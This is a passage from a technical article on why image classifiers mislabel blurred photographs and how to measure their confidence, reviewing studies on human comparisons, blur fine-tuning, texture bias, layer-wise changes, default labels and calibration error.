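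The wheelchair test includes SigLIP 2, a more recent model that Google trained on pictures with text. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as the most stable under blur applied after resizing. Its score fell from 0.690 to 0.529 at a sigma of 4, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's fell from 0.892 to 0.598. But SigLIP 2 takes pictures 384 pixels square and the other networks take 224, so the same sigma covers a smaller part of its picture. A sigma of 4 at 384 pixels corresponds to about 2.3 at 224. At a sigma of 2, ResNet-50 lost 0.126 and EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.161, the same as SigLIP 2 lost at 4. Most of SigLIP 2's apparent stability may therefore come from its larger input. ConvNeXt-Tiny still scored higher at the strongest blur, although with 194 test photographs a small lead could easily be chance.

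### Comparisons with people

A network's loss of accuracy is easier to judge if we know how well people do on the same pictures. If people fail too, the blur has probably removed the information needed to classify them. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to tell ten breeds of dog apart, and excluded one who scored only 8% on sharp pictures. The participants could study 25 example photographs of each breed and look at them again during the test. They had unlimited time for each picture and, like a classifier, had to choose a breed even if they were unsure.

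The test used 100 photographs with a blur sigma of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Each photograph first appeared at its blurriest. If the participant got it wrong, it came back later with less blur, and so on down to the sharp version. After a right answer, Dodge and Karam assumed that the participant would also have recognised all the sharper versions. Because of this order, participants could not rely on having seen a dog sharp to recognise it blurred. VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 went through the same procedure.

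People and networks did about equally well on sharp pictures, with people averaging 92.9%, but people did much better on blurred ones. Fine-tuning the networks on blurred dogs helped, but they still scored well below the people. Since people could recognise many of the blurred dogs, the networks' failures can't all come from missing information.

The procedure gives people a small advantage because they get another try after each wrong guess. Someone who guesses at random among ten breeds is right 10% of the time at the first showing, but by the fifth showing has credit for about 41% of the photographs. A network that gives every blurred dog the same label stays at 10%, and at strong blur the networks without fine-tuning put most photographs into one or two breeds. The comparison is therefore fairest at the strongest blur, where people have had only one try.

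A second experiment used an easier task but gave people less time. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed eight people pictures from eight easy categories, such as elephants and flamingos, for a tenth of a second each, too short for the eyes to move to another part of the picture. People still did far better than networks trained only on sharp pictures. Networks fine-tuned on distorted pictures came close to people at most levels of distortion and fell behind only at the strongest, where repeated guessing helps people least. Dodge and Karam caution that colour alone may be enough to identify some of these animals, and blur mostly preserves the colour of a large animal such as a flamingo.

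More recent work suggests that training can close the accuracy gap between networks and people, at least for short label lists. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared networks with people, using about 83,000 human answers on 16 categories of object. Networks trained on one kind of distortion, or on a mixture of noise-like distortions, were significantly more accurate than people. Three ordinary networks, including VGG-19, did not differ significantly from people. But these results combine 12 kinds of distortion, among them rotation and reduced contrast, so they don't show whether networks or people are better at recognizing blurred images. They also leave the question open for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, because nobody has collected matching human answers for more than 16 categories.

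People and networks still make different mistakes. Caglar and colleagues tested whether confusion between pairs of categories ran mainly in one direction, as it would if a network often labeled tigers as deer but rarely labeled deer as tigers. People showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs, with an average difference of about 4 percentage points. Networks showed it in only 54% of pairs, but the average difference was 14 points. Fifteen newer models, including CLIP and other large ones, also had fewer but stronger one-way confusions than people. The most common wrong label often changed with the type of distortion.

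These one-way confusions can distort the accuracy for individual labels. A network that labels every heavily blurred animal a deer will score 100% on deer and 0% on tigers. A tester should therefore record which wrong labels the network gives at each strength of blur, as well as how many. If the network also mislabels many other animals as deer, the tiger's label is part of a general pattern and has little to do with that photograph.

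## Finding out why blur changes the label

A network may mislabel a blurred tiger because the blur has removed details that anyone would need to recognise it. If enough detail remains, the network may fail because it was trained only on sharp photographs or because its design handles blur poorly. Training on blurred examples can help a network that has been trained only on sharp ones, but if the necessary details are gone, only a better photograph will help.

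### Training on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested these possibilities by fine-tuning VGG-16, which means that they continued its training on new examples. They took the network as its developers had released it and gave it three more epochs, or passes through ImageNet's training photographs, with some of the photographs blurred. They left its design alone. These are its top-five accuracies on the validation photographs at scale 256, with each column showing a different mix of training pictures:

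| Test photographs | No fine-tuning | Sharp and radius 4 | Sharp and radius 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 91.36% | 91.03% | 16.10% | 90.56% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 89.84% | 85.39% | 67.03% | 87.79% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 66.90% | 87.88% | 88.43% | 82.36% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 73.18% | 79.60% | 60.52% | 88.84% |
| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.32% | 81.09% | 80.62% | 28.02% | 88.52% |

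Fine-tuning on sharp photographs and photographs blurred at radius 8 raised accuracy at radius 8 from 60.97% to 87.88%, recovering about 27 of the roughly 30 points the original network had lost to this blur. Accuracy on sharp photographs barely changed, so the gain came from the blurred examples rather than from extra training in general.

A network cannot use information that is missing from a picture, so the radius-8 photographs must still contain enough to put the right label among the top five about 88% of the time. Lost information can therefore explain at most about 3 of the 30 points. The network's design isn't the main problem either, because the same design did well after three epochs. Lost detail may account for more of the top-one errors, however, because a network that recognises a spaniel but can't make out the breed can still get the right label into its top five by listing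 several spaniels.

The network fine-tuned only on radius-8 photographs provides the clearest evidence of a training mismatch. Its accuracy fell from 88.43% at radius 8 to 67.03% at radius 4 and 16.10% on sharp photographs. Missing information can't explain this drop, because sharp photographs contain everything the blurred ones do and more.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried deblurring the photographs instead of changing the network. On ten photographs per label, the original VGG-16 scored 90.60% on the sharp versions, 61.57% on versions blurred at radius 8, and 87.00% after those were deblurred with a method that was given the exact kernel. The method uses general knowledge of what photographs look like but no information about the labels. It took about four minutes per picture, and the exact kernel of a real photograph is usually unknown, so this is a poor remedy. But a tester who can't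 retrain a network can use it for diagnosis, by blurring a photograph with a known kernel, deblurring it, and checking whether the right label comes back.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion at a much stronger blur. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues blurred 10 to 20% of ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 training images, its accuracy on images blurred at a sigma of 2 rose from about 20% to above 80%, averaged over ten runs. Even this blur evidently left enough detail to tell a ship from a horse. It may not leave enough to tell two dog breeds apart, because the detail a classifier needs depends on its label set.

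Lost information matters more in tasks that require precise edges. Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel and so has to trace each object's outline. Its score, which measures the overlap between its regions and the correct ones, fell from 70.0% on sharp photographs to 23.1% with blur of radius 8. Fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. They think this is mainly because blur mixes the colours on either side of an outline, which makes the boundary harder to find.

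Training on one kind of blur may not help with another. Fine-tuning on sharp photographs and photographs defocused at radius 8 raised accuracy under camera shake by about 11 points but lowered it under straight-line motion blur from 83.32% to 80.62%. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to motion blur, unlike defocus, acting in only one direction. Fine-tuning on camera shake improved accuracy under both. The strength of the training blur also matters, since training at radius 4 recovered only 6 of the 30 points lost at radius 8. If a network still fails on real photographs after training on Gaussian blur, the photographs may have a different kind or strength of blur.

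### Texture and shape

Fine-tuning shows that what VGG-16 had learned from sharp photographs worked poorly on blurred ones, but it doesn't identify what the network had learned. Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks may rely on specific textures, such as fur, which blur removes. If this is right, networks should classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a network that classifies by shape should perform better on blurred images.

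Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested both predictions in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). For the first, they used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

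Ten people and four networks classified these images into 16 categories. Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise both, but they chose the texture more often. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

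Training on ImageNet can easily lead a network to rely on small local patterns, because these are enough to classify most of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues report results for versions of ResNet-50 that examine only small patches and can't relate distant parts of a picture to one another. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% top-five accuracy. With 33 × 33 pixels it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A Gaussian blur with a sigma of 4 spreads each point of light over an area wider than the smallest of these patches, so a network that depended on such patterns would lose most of the information it uses. The result shows that ordinary networks could work this way, but doesn't prove that they do.

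For the second prediction, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the label matching the shape 81% of the time. It was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 under every kind of distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, except blur, to which it was more sensitive.

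Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the painted pictures contained an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. If so, the usual contrast between texture and shape is misleading for blur, because a network can recognise a shape from a crisp contour, and blur softens contours as well as stripes. Recognising blurred images depends on using coarse detail, which the network had little need to learn from either the ordinary or the painted pictures. The painted pictures weren't blurred, so the mismatch between training and test images remained.

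Another result gives the texture explanation more support. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on the ordinary and painted pictures together. This greatly improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, including defocus, glass and motion blur but not zoom blur. The average Corruption Error fell from 76.7% to 69.3%, although the network had never trained on any of these corruptions. But the combined set was twice as large and far more varied, and performance also improved on noise, snow and fog, so the greater variety may have helped as much as any shift towards shape.

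Texture reliance and training mismatch are compatible explanations. The same ResNet-50 architecture learned to rely on texture from one set of images and on shape from another, so the preference comes largely from the training images. When a network trained on sharp photographs fails on blurred ones, its learned reliance on texture is probably part of the reason.

A tester can check whether a network relies on a tiger's stripes by making two copies of one photograph, one with a blurred body and a sharp outline, and the other with a sharp body and a blurred outline. If the label changes only when the body is blurred, the network probably depended on the stripes. The blur should fade in gradually, because an abrupt boundary between sharp and blurred areas would add an edge that isn't in the original photograph.

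### Changes from layer to layer

Another way to study the error is to follow it through the network. Dodge and Karam compared VGG-16's responses to the sharp Persian cat with its responses to the blurred one, which it classified as a toy poodle. Blur changed the responses only slightly in the first of the 13 convolutional layers, but a great deal in the last. Noise, by contrast, already activated many filters in the first layer.

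Dodge and Karam conclude that small changes in the first layer grow through the network. Modest growth at each step would be enough to make the change large by the last layer. If the relative change grew by 20% (an invented figure) at each of the 12 steps from the first convolutional layer to the last, a 5% change would become about 45%.

A tester with access to a network's inner layers can measure this growth. If $h_\ell(I)$ is the list of responses in layer $\ell$ to the sharp image $I$, and $h_\ell(B)$ the list for the blurred image $B$, the relative change is

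$$r_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_\ell(B)-h_\ell(I)\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell(I)\rVert},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The result needs a standard of comparison. One option is to calculate the same figure for two different sharp photographs of tigers that the network labels correctly, since the network tolerates that much difference without changing its answer.

Vasiljevic and colleagues used a cruder measure. They counted how many responses switched between positive and zero when they blurred the picture. They found clear differences at all five depths they tested in VGG-16, including the earliest. A slight change is enough to switch a response that was close to zero, so this result need not contradict Dodge and Karam's. Both comparisons use a single image, so neither shows how large the changes typically are.

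When the same comparison was run on a VGG-16 fine-tuned on a mix of sharp and defocused photographs, the network's early responses to the sharp and blurred versions still differed a lot, but its responses at the last of the five depths were similar. The later layers had learned to produce nearly the same result from different early responses, so a change in the early layers doesn't have to lead to the wrong label. An untuned network goes wrong as that change grows through the layers, but the growth depends on weights that training can alter.

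A network can mislabel a blurred image even when it responds to the right part of the picture. In *An Introduction to Deep Visual Explanation*, Babiker and Goebel (2017) mapped where VGG-16 responded most strongly in a photograph of a traffic light. The network gave the right label under mild blur but a wrong one under stronger blur, although the map still highlighted the right region. They conclude that the network relies on specific features in that region and fails when blur alters them.

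This fits the texture explanation, but it is weak evidence. Babiker and Goebel illustrate it with one photograph and don't count how often it happens. Their map also adds up filtered responses from the network's last pooling layer regardless of which label each response supports. The map can show that the traffic light produced strong responses, but not whether those responses favoured "traffic light" or the wrong label.

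Even so, a map of this kind can help a tester judge whether an error comes from the background or from lost detail. A network labeled Marcinek's golden retriever a "taxi" because of its background, and sharp grass behind a blurred tiger could cause a similar error. If the highlighted region moves from the animal to the grass when the animal blurs, the background is the likelier cause. If the region stays on the animal, the blur has probably removed details the network needs.

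### One label for every picture

Some networks put most of the blurred dogs into one or two breeds, and Dodge and Karam also found a similar pattern in their test with eight easy categories. A network trained without distorted pictures tended to give strongly distorted pictures a single label, whatever they showed. Such a label can be called a default label.

To find out whether "deer" is a network's default label, a tester can draw up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true label received each answer. Here is an invented one for 400 strongly blurred photographs, 100 of each animal:

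| True label | Answer: tiger | Answer: deer | Answer: dog | Answer: elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 12 | 78 | 6 | 4 |
| Deer | 1 | 95 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 70 | 26 | 2 |
| Elephant | 1 | 73 | 4 | 22 |
| All photographs | 16 | 316 | 39 | 29 |

The bottom row shows that the network's default label is "deer", which it gave to 79% of the photographs although only 25% show a deer. It called 78% of the tigers deer, but also 70% of the dogs and 73% of the elephants, so the error is hardly specific to tigers. If it had called 78% of the tigers deer but only a few of the dogs and elephants, the tester would have good reason to look at the stripes and the outline.

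The test set should contain equal numbers of each label, as in this example. Otherwise the network may give one label often simply because that animal is common in the test set. The tester also needs a matrix for the sharp photographs, to see whether the network favoured "deer" before any blurring. Each blur kernel and strength needs a separate matrix too.

Keeping the raw counts is safer than converting them to percentages straight away. Dodge and Karam's published matrices group the pictures by the network's answer and scale each group to add up to one. In that format, the "deer" answers in the invented example would appear as 25% tigers, 30% deer, 22% dogs and 23% elephants. That even spread is typical of a default label, but the scaling hides that the network answered "deer" 316 times and "tiger" only 16 times.

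As sigma grows, every photograph turns into a nearly flat patch of its own average colour. A classifier has to give nearly identical answers to nearly identical pictures, so some default label is unavoidable at extreme blur. A tester can get an idea of that label by giving the network a few plain grey or brown images, although the label at moderate blur may differ.

Under moderate blur, by contrast, the pictures still differ in ways a classifier can use. When Dodge and Karam fine-tuned the network on distorted pictures, its pattern of confusions became more like that of people, so the earlier collapse to one label came mostly from the network's training and not from the photographs. Their blur test used only 80 photographs across the eight categories, so their confusion matrices are better evidence of the general pattern than of any particular confusion.

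### A theory of fragility in high dimensions

A recent theory offers a more general reason why small changes can mislead a network. The University of Iowa (2026) announced that its researchers had found mathematical evidence for why image classifiers are easy to trick, and illustrated it with a panda image that a model labelled "bubble" after they altered its pixels. The underlying paper, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), compares the smallest change that makes a network switch labels with the smallest change that makes an ideal classifier do so.

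In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues consider, there are $d$ training images, each a list of $d$ random numbers with its own label. The ideal classifier picks the nearest training image. Any two images are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a change has to be about half that size to mislead it. The network has to output 1 for an image's own label and 0 for all the others. A linear network can do this only by ignoring every direction that the other images occupy, so its output for each label depends only on the small part of that label's image that lies outside those directions. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. An attacker needs to alter only that small part, and the change required doesn't grow with $d$. The network's tolerance can therefore be as low as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the ideal classifier's. For an input of 150,528 values, like VGG-16's, that is about 1/388.

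This result concerns the worst possible change, and blur is not such a change. The difference is easiest to see in the gap $g$ between the deer logit and the tiger logit. For a small change from the sharp image $I$ to the blurred image $B$, the gap changes by approximately

$$\Delta g\approx\lVert\nabla g\rVert\,\lVert B-I\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Here $\nabla g$ is the gradient, the direction in which a change to the pixels raises the gap fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the change that blur makes. An attacker chooses a change with $\cos\theta=1$. For a random change to 150,528 values, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 0.0026 in size. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory, where a network tolerates random changes that grow with $\sqrt{d}$ but not worst-case changes of that size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*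 (Fawzi, 2015) had already shown that robustness to random noise is clearly distinct from robustness to adversarial changes.

Blur depends on the picture and always removes fine detail, so it is neither a random change nor a worst-case one. It could align with the gradient better than random noise does, particularly in a network that relies on texture, but the theory does not determine how much better. Blur can also mislead a network simply by changing the image a lot. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues calculated changes that made a network label four photographs of English springer spaniels as Afghan hounds. These changes were 3 to 4% as large as the difference between each spaniel photograph and a real photograph of an Afghan hound.

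Gao and colleagues did not test blur. Their other experiments used five handwritten sevens and small networks with up to 17 inputs, and they say the analysis still has to be extended to more general data and networks. A shorter version of the work has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026). To connect the theory to blur, someone would have to measure $\cos\theta$ for many blurred photographs, before and after fine-tuning, and check whether it predicts which labels change. The formula holds only for small changes, so the test should start with mild blur.

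## Measuring whether the wrong answers are confident

A confusion matrix counts wrong labels but does not record the network's confidence in them. The tester therefore also needs to save the confidence of every answer, and preferably all the softmax probabilities.

### Confident errors, calibration error and entropy

The most direct measure is the share of mistakes that are confident errors. Suppose a tester blurs 1,000 photographs, sets the threshold at 80%, and gets these invented results:

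| Confidence | Photographs | Mean confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 600 | 90% | 420 (70%) | 180 |
| Below 80% | 400 | 50% | 180 (45%) | 220 |

The classifier made 400 mistakes, and 180 of them were confident errors. Those 180 are 45% of the mistakes, 30% of the high-confidence answers and 18% of all the photographs, so a report has to state which total its percentage is based on. The 30% matters more than the 45% to someone deciding whether to accept a high-confidence answer. With 400 mistakes, the 45% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, and with only 40 it would be uncertain by about 15.

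The expected calibration error (ECE) uses all the answers, right and wrong, and needs no threshold. For $M$ groups of answers with similar confidence, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ are the group's accuracy and mean confidence, and $n$ is the total number of answers. With the two groups in the table,

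$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times|0.70-0.90|+0.4\times|0.45-0.50|=0.12+0.02=0.14.$$

ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. To find the direction, the tester can compare the mean confidence of the whole batch, 74%, with its accuracy, 60%. The difference is again 14 points, because this classifier was overconfident in both groups. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the two gaps would have partly cancelled. In general,

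$$\big|\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}\big|\le \mathrm{ECE},$$

so a small ECE rules out a large overall excess of confidence.

A small ECE doesn't make the confidence useful for finding mistakes, though, as the perfectly calibrated share-price model showed.

The number of groups also affects the result. If a tester sorts 1,000 answers into 100 groups of ten, even a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right about half the time would show an ECE of about 0.12, because the accuracy of ten answers varies a lot by chance. With ten groups of 100, it would be about 0.04. Minderer and colleagues show in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this chance error is largest when accuracy is near 50% and smaller when it is near 0 or 100%. Blur can therefore raise the measured ECE just by bringing a very accurate classifier closer to 50%. They also found that the choice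 of groups could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. They used 100 groups themselves, but with 40,000 photographs.

Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the labels. For one image with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, it is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the classifier gives one label 100%, and $\ln N$ if it divides the probability evenly among $N$ labels, so $e^{H}$ converts any entropy into an equivalent number of equally likely labels. In the earlier three-label example, "deer" at 91% corresponds to 1.4 labels and "deer" at 48% to 2.9.

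A tester can calculate entropy without knowing the right labels, which helps with unlabeled photographs from real use. Where the labels are known, it is better to average entropy separately for right and wrong answers, because a classifier could have high entropy on the blurred photographs it gets right and low entropy on its mistakes.

### Evidence that blur lowers confidence

Vasiljevic and colleagues calculated the average entropy of VGG-16's predictions on ImageNet's validation images, at scale 256, before and after fine-tuning the network on a mix of sharp and defocused images. They also reported the cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the network gave the right label.

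| Photographs | Entropy, original | Cross-entropy, original | Entropy, fine-tuned | Cross-entropy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 2.61 | 2.65 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 3.80 | 3.87 | 1.66 | 1.68 |

If the entropies were computed with natural logarithms, as is usual, the original network's values correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 14 and 45 labels. Over the same range, its top-five accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. Vasiljevic and colleagues conclude that the network's predictions on blurred images are unreliable but made with low confidence.

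Fine-tuning made the network both more accurate and more confident. At radius 8, the entropy now corresponds to only about 5 labels, and top-five accuracy is 87.01%. The original network's low confidence, like its mistakes, therefore came mostly from a lack of training on blurred pictures.

An average entropy of 3.80 is compatible with many confident errors. With 1,000 labels, an answer with at least 90% confidence has an entropy of at most about 1.02, while a completely even spread has an entropy of 6.91. The average could be 3.80 with up to 53% of the answers at 90% confidence or higher, if the network spread its probability almost evenly across the labels for the remaining answers. Such a sharp split is unlikely, but only a count of the confident errors would rule it out.

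The cross-entropy column provides better evidence about calibration. If $q_i$ is the probability that the network gave the right label of image $i$, the cross-entropy is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i.$$

Cross-entropy is the average loss a network actually gets, and average entropy is the loss it would get, apart from chance, if its probabilities were correct, meaning that labels with a 30% probability were right 30% of the time. An overconfident network's cross-entropy is higher than its entropy because its probabilities imply too small a loss. VGG-16's cross-entropy and entropy were within 2% of each other at all three levels of sharpness, which suggests that its confidence was about right on average.

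The two averages are equal exactly when no single rescaling of all the logits would reduce the cross-entropy on those photographs. VGG-16's logits were therefore on nearly the right scale even for pictures much blurrier than its training images. But the small difference between the averages grew from 0.02 on sharp photographs to 0.04 at radius 4 and 0.06 at radius 8, which is a sign of slightly increasing overconfidence.

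Nearly equal entropy and cross-entropy do not prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a hypothetical two-label classifier might give half its answers at 90% confidence and get 80% of them right, and give the other half at 80% confidence and get 96% right. Its entropy and cross-entropy are both about 0.41, but its ECE is 0.13. Its confidence is also misleading for finding mistakes, because the less confident answers are right more often. Vasiljevic and colleagues do not report an ECE, so their averages can't rule out a milder version of this problem.

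The testing procedure may also have affected the network's confidence. At scale 256, VGG-16 processes a typical photograph as about eight overlapping squares, and the procedure averaged the logarithms of its probabilities over all of them. This lowers confidence when the most likely class differs between squares. For example, if the network assigns 90% to "tiger" and 10% to "deer" on one square, and the reverse on another, the combined probability is 50% for each.

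Averaging can also raise confidence. Suppose two squares both give "deer" 60%, but one gives "tiger" 39% and "dog" 1% while the other gives "tiger" 1% and "dog" 39%. Neither "tiger" nor "dog" scores well in both squares, so the combined answer is "deer" at about 83%. Vasiljevic and colleagues don't give results for single squares, so it isn't clear which effect was stronger. They averaged in the same way for sharp photographs, so averaging could explain the rise in entropy only if blur made the squares disagree more. A tester whose software processes each picture only once should measure its confidence without averaging.

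### Evidence that confidence falls too little

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether confidence stays accurate when images change. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, including several blurs, at five strengths each. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They compared the ordinary softmax confidence with several alternatives, among them:

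- temperature scaling, which rescales the logits using undistorted pictures;
- dropout, which switches off random units and averages the output over 128 runs;
- last-layer dropout, which does the same only just before the final layer;
- an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

The ECE of every method was fairly low at the weakest distortions and rose as the distortion became stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted pictures but considerably worse calibration on strongly distorted ones. The ensembles held up best. This table summarises the ECE over all 80 distorted versions of each test set.

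| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

These figures combine blur with noise, weather effects and other damage, so they don't give the ECE for blur alone. Ovadia and colleagues published curves for Gaussian blur at the middle strength, in which high-confidence answers from ensembles and dropout were right more often than those from the other methods. In a further test with increasing Gaussian blur, five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because networks with twice as many filters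 were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

Minderer and colleagues tested AlexNet, several families of large convolutional networks, CLIP, and two designs that do not rely on convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, to see whether newer designs have the same problem. On ImageNet-C, error rate and ECE generally rose with severity, but ECE rose more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Calibration also tended to worsen less in larger networks than in smaller ones of the same design, although the larger networks were often slightly worse calibrated on sharp photographs.

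For the three best families, the ECE changed much less than the error rate. Minderer and colleagues suggest that losing accuracy is likely to matter more in practice than losing calibration for such networks. But most of the networks were already slightly overconfident on sharp photographs, and became more so as the pictures differed more from their training images. As in the test by Ovadia and colleagues, the results combine blur with other corruptions.

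One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, showed the opposite trend, with its ECE falling as the corruption became more severe. Minderer and colleagues trace this to underconfidence on sharp photographs. Suppose a network gets 80% of sharp photographs right with a mean confidence of 70%, and 58% of corrupted ones right with a mean confidence of 60%. Accuracy falls by 22 points and confidence by only 10, yet the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2. The network looks better calibrated because its underconfidence on sharp photographs happens to offset the effect of the corruption.

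The likely cause is label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less than 100% to the right label and a little to all the others. Only this family in the comparison was trained that way. After the researchers corrected its confidence on sharp photographs, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity, as it did for the other families. A tester who sees calibration improve under blur should therefore check whether the network was underconfident on sharp photographs.

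*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older models became less well calibrated as images moved further from their training data, while the ECE of current-generation models fell even as they lost accuracy. It also reports that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had a higher ECE than some older designs on familiar images, and that temperature scaling largely corrected this. A logit scale that was wrong from the start would fit Minderer and colleagues' explanation for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. The falling ECE may then be a poor guide to how these models would behave after their confidence was corrected on sharp images.

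Measurements from 2026 also vary by task. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested networks that find camouflaged objects. The ECE of one of them, SINet-v2, rose from 0.024 on clean images to 0.039 on damaged ones, while that of a network with an extra component for estimating uncertainty rose from 0.029 to 0.035. These values are small compared with those for ImageNet, perhaps because these networks mark which pixels belong to an object, and most pixels may be easy background. The figures shouldn't be used to predict the ECE of a classifier that gives one label to a whole photograph.

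*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked large models for satellite and aerial pictures by accuracy and by ECE. Under most conditions, the two rankings agreed on roughly 70 to 80% of pairs of models, where chance would give 50%. The more accurate model is therefore often the better calibrated one, but not reliably enough to skip measuring calibration. Motion blur was one of the milder corruptions in that test. Under it, the more accurate models still tended to have confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones, which was less true under cloud or sensor noise.

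### How both findings can be true

Confidence can fall with blur and still be too high, if accuracy falls faster. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of 1,000 sharp photographs right with a mean confidence of 82%. When the same photographs are blurred, it gets 40% right with a mean confidence of 58%. The 24-point drop in confidence shows that the classifier responds to blur. Comparing confidence with accuracy shows that it is also badly overconfident, because the gap between them has grown from 2 points to 18.

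The number of confident errors can also rise while mistakes become less confident on average. In the same invented case, the network makes 200 mistakes on the sharp photographs and 600 on the blurred ones. If 25% of the mistakes on sharp photographs and 15% of those on blurred ones are confident, the number of confident errors rises from 50 to 90. A user who has to deal with every confident error would find the blurred photographs worse, although the network's lower confidence makes a typical mistake on them easier to catch.

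Ovadia and colleagues' results imply that confidence fell on distorted images. For three quarters of the distorted versions of ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an ECE of at most 0.164. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence can't exceed the ECE, so if the model's accuracy on one of these versions was 40%, its mean confidence was at most about 56%. ResNet-50 gets about three quarters of sharp photographs right, so unless it was badly underconfident on those, its mean confidence must have dropped a long way. The limit is looser for CIFAR-10, where the upper quartile of the ECE was 0.288, so an accuracy of 40% would allow a mean confidence of up to 69%.

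*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) used a method that sets score thresholds on clean images and then lists every label that passes, so a picture can receive one label, several or none. On ImageNet-C's defocus blur at severity 3, no label passed for 26.8% of the photographs, so the scores had clearly fallen for many of them. Only 50.0% received a list that included the right label. The other 23.2% received only wrong labels, and they made up nearly a third of the photographs that received any label.

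The tests by Vasiljevic and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues also differ in ways that make a direct comparison unsafe:

- **The network.** VGG-16 is shallower than ResNet-50 and does not use batch normalization, a step that rescales the responses inside a network during training. Guo and colleagues found that depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all influence calibration.
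- **The pictures.** The entropy figures come from two strengths of defocus blur. The ECE figures combine 16 distortions at five strengths, and some of these may produce much more overconfidence than blur does.
- **The measure.** Entropy and cross-entropy take account of all 1,000 labels, and opposite errors can cancel when we compare their averages. ECE considers only the winning label, and gaps in different groups can't cancel.
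- **The averaging.** VGG-16's output was an average over several squares of each picture. This resembles an ensemble, the method that Ovadia and colleagues found best calibrated under strong distortion, although here a single network produced all the outputs.

Any of these could explain why VGG-16 looks well calibrated and ResNet-50 doesn't. To find out which, someone would have to run both networks on the same defocused photographs, using one square crop from each, and calculate ECE and cross-entropy for each network. Until then, the results are compatible, and neither measures the share of errors on blurred images that are made with high confidence.

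### High confidence without good evidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a network can be highly confident about a picture that contains little evidence for its answer. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of pictures and keeps those that score best. The score was the confidence AlexNet gave to a label, and the algorithm searched for the best picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at once.

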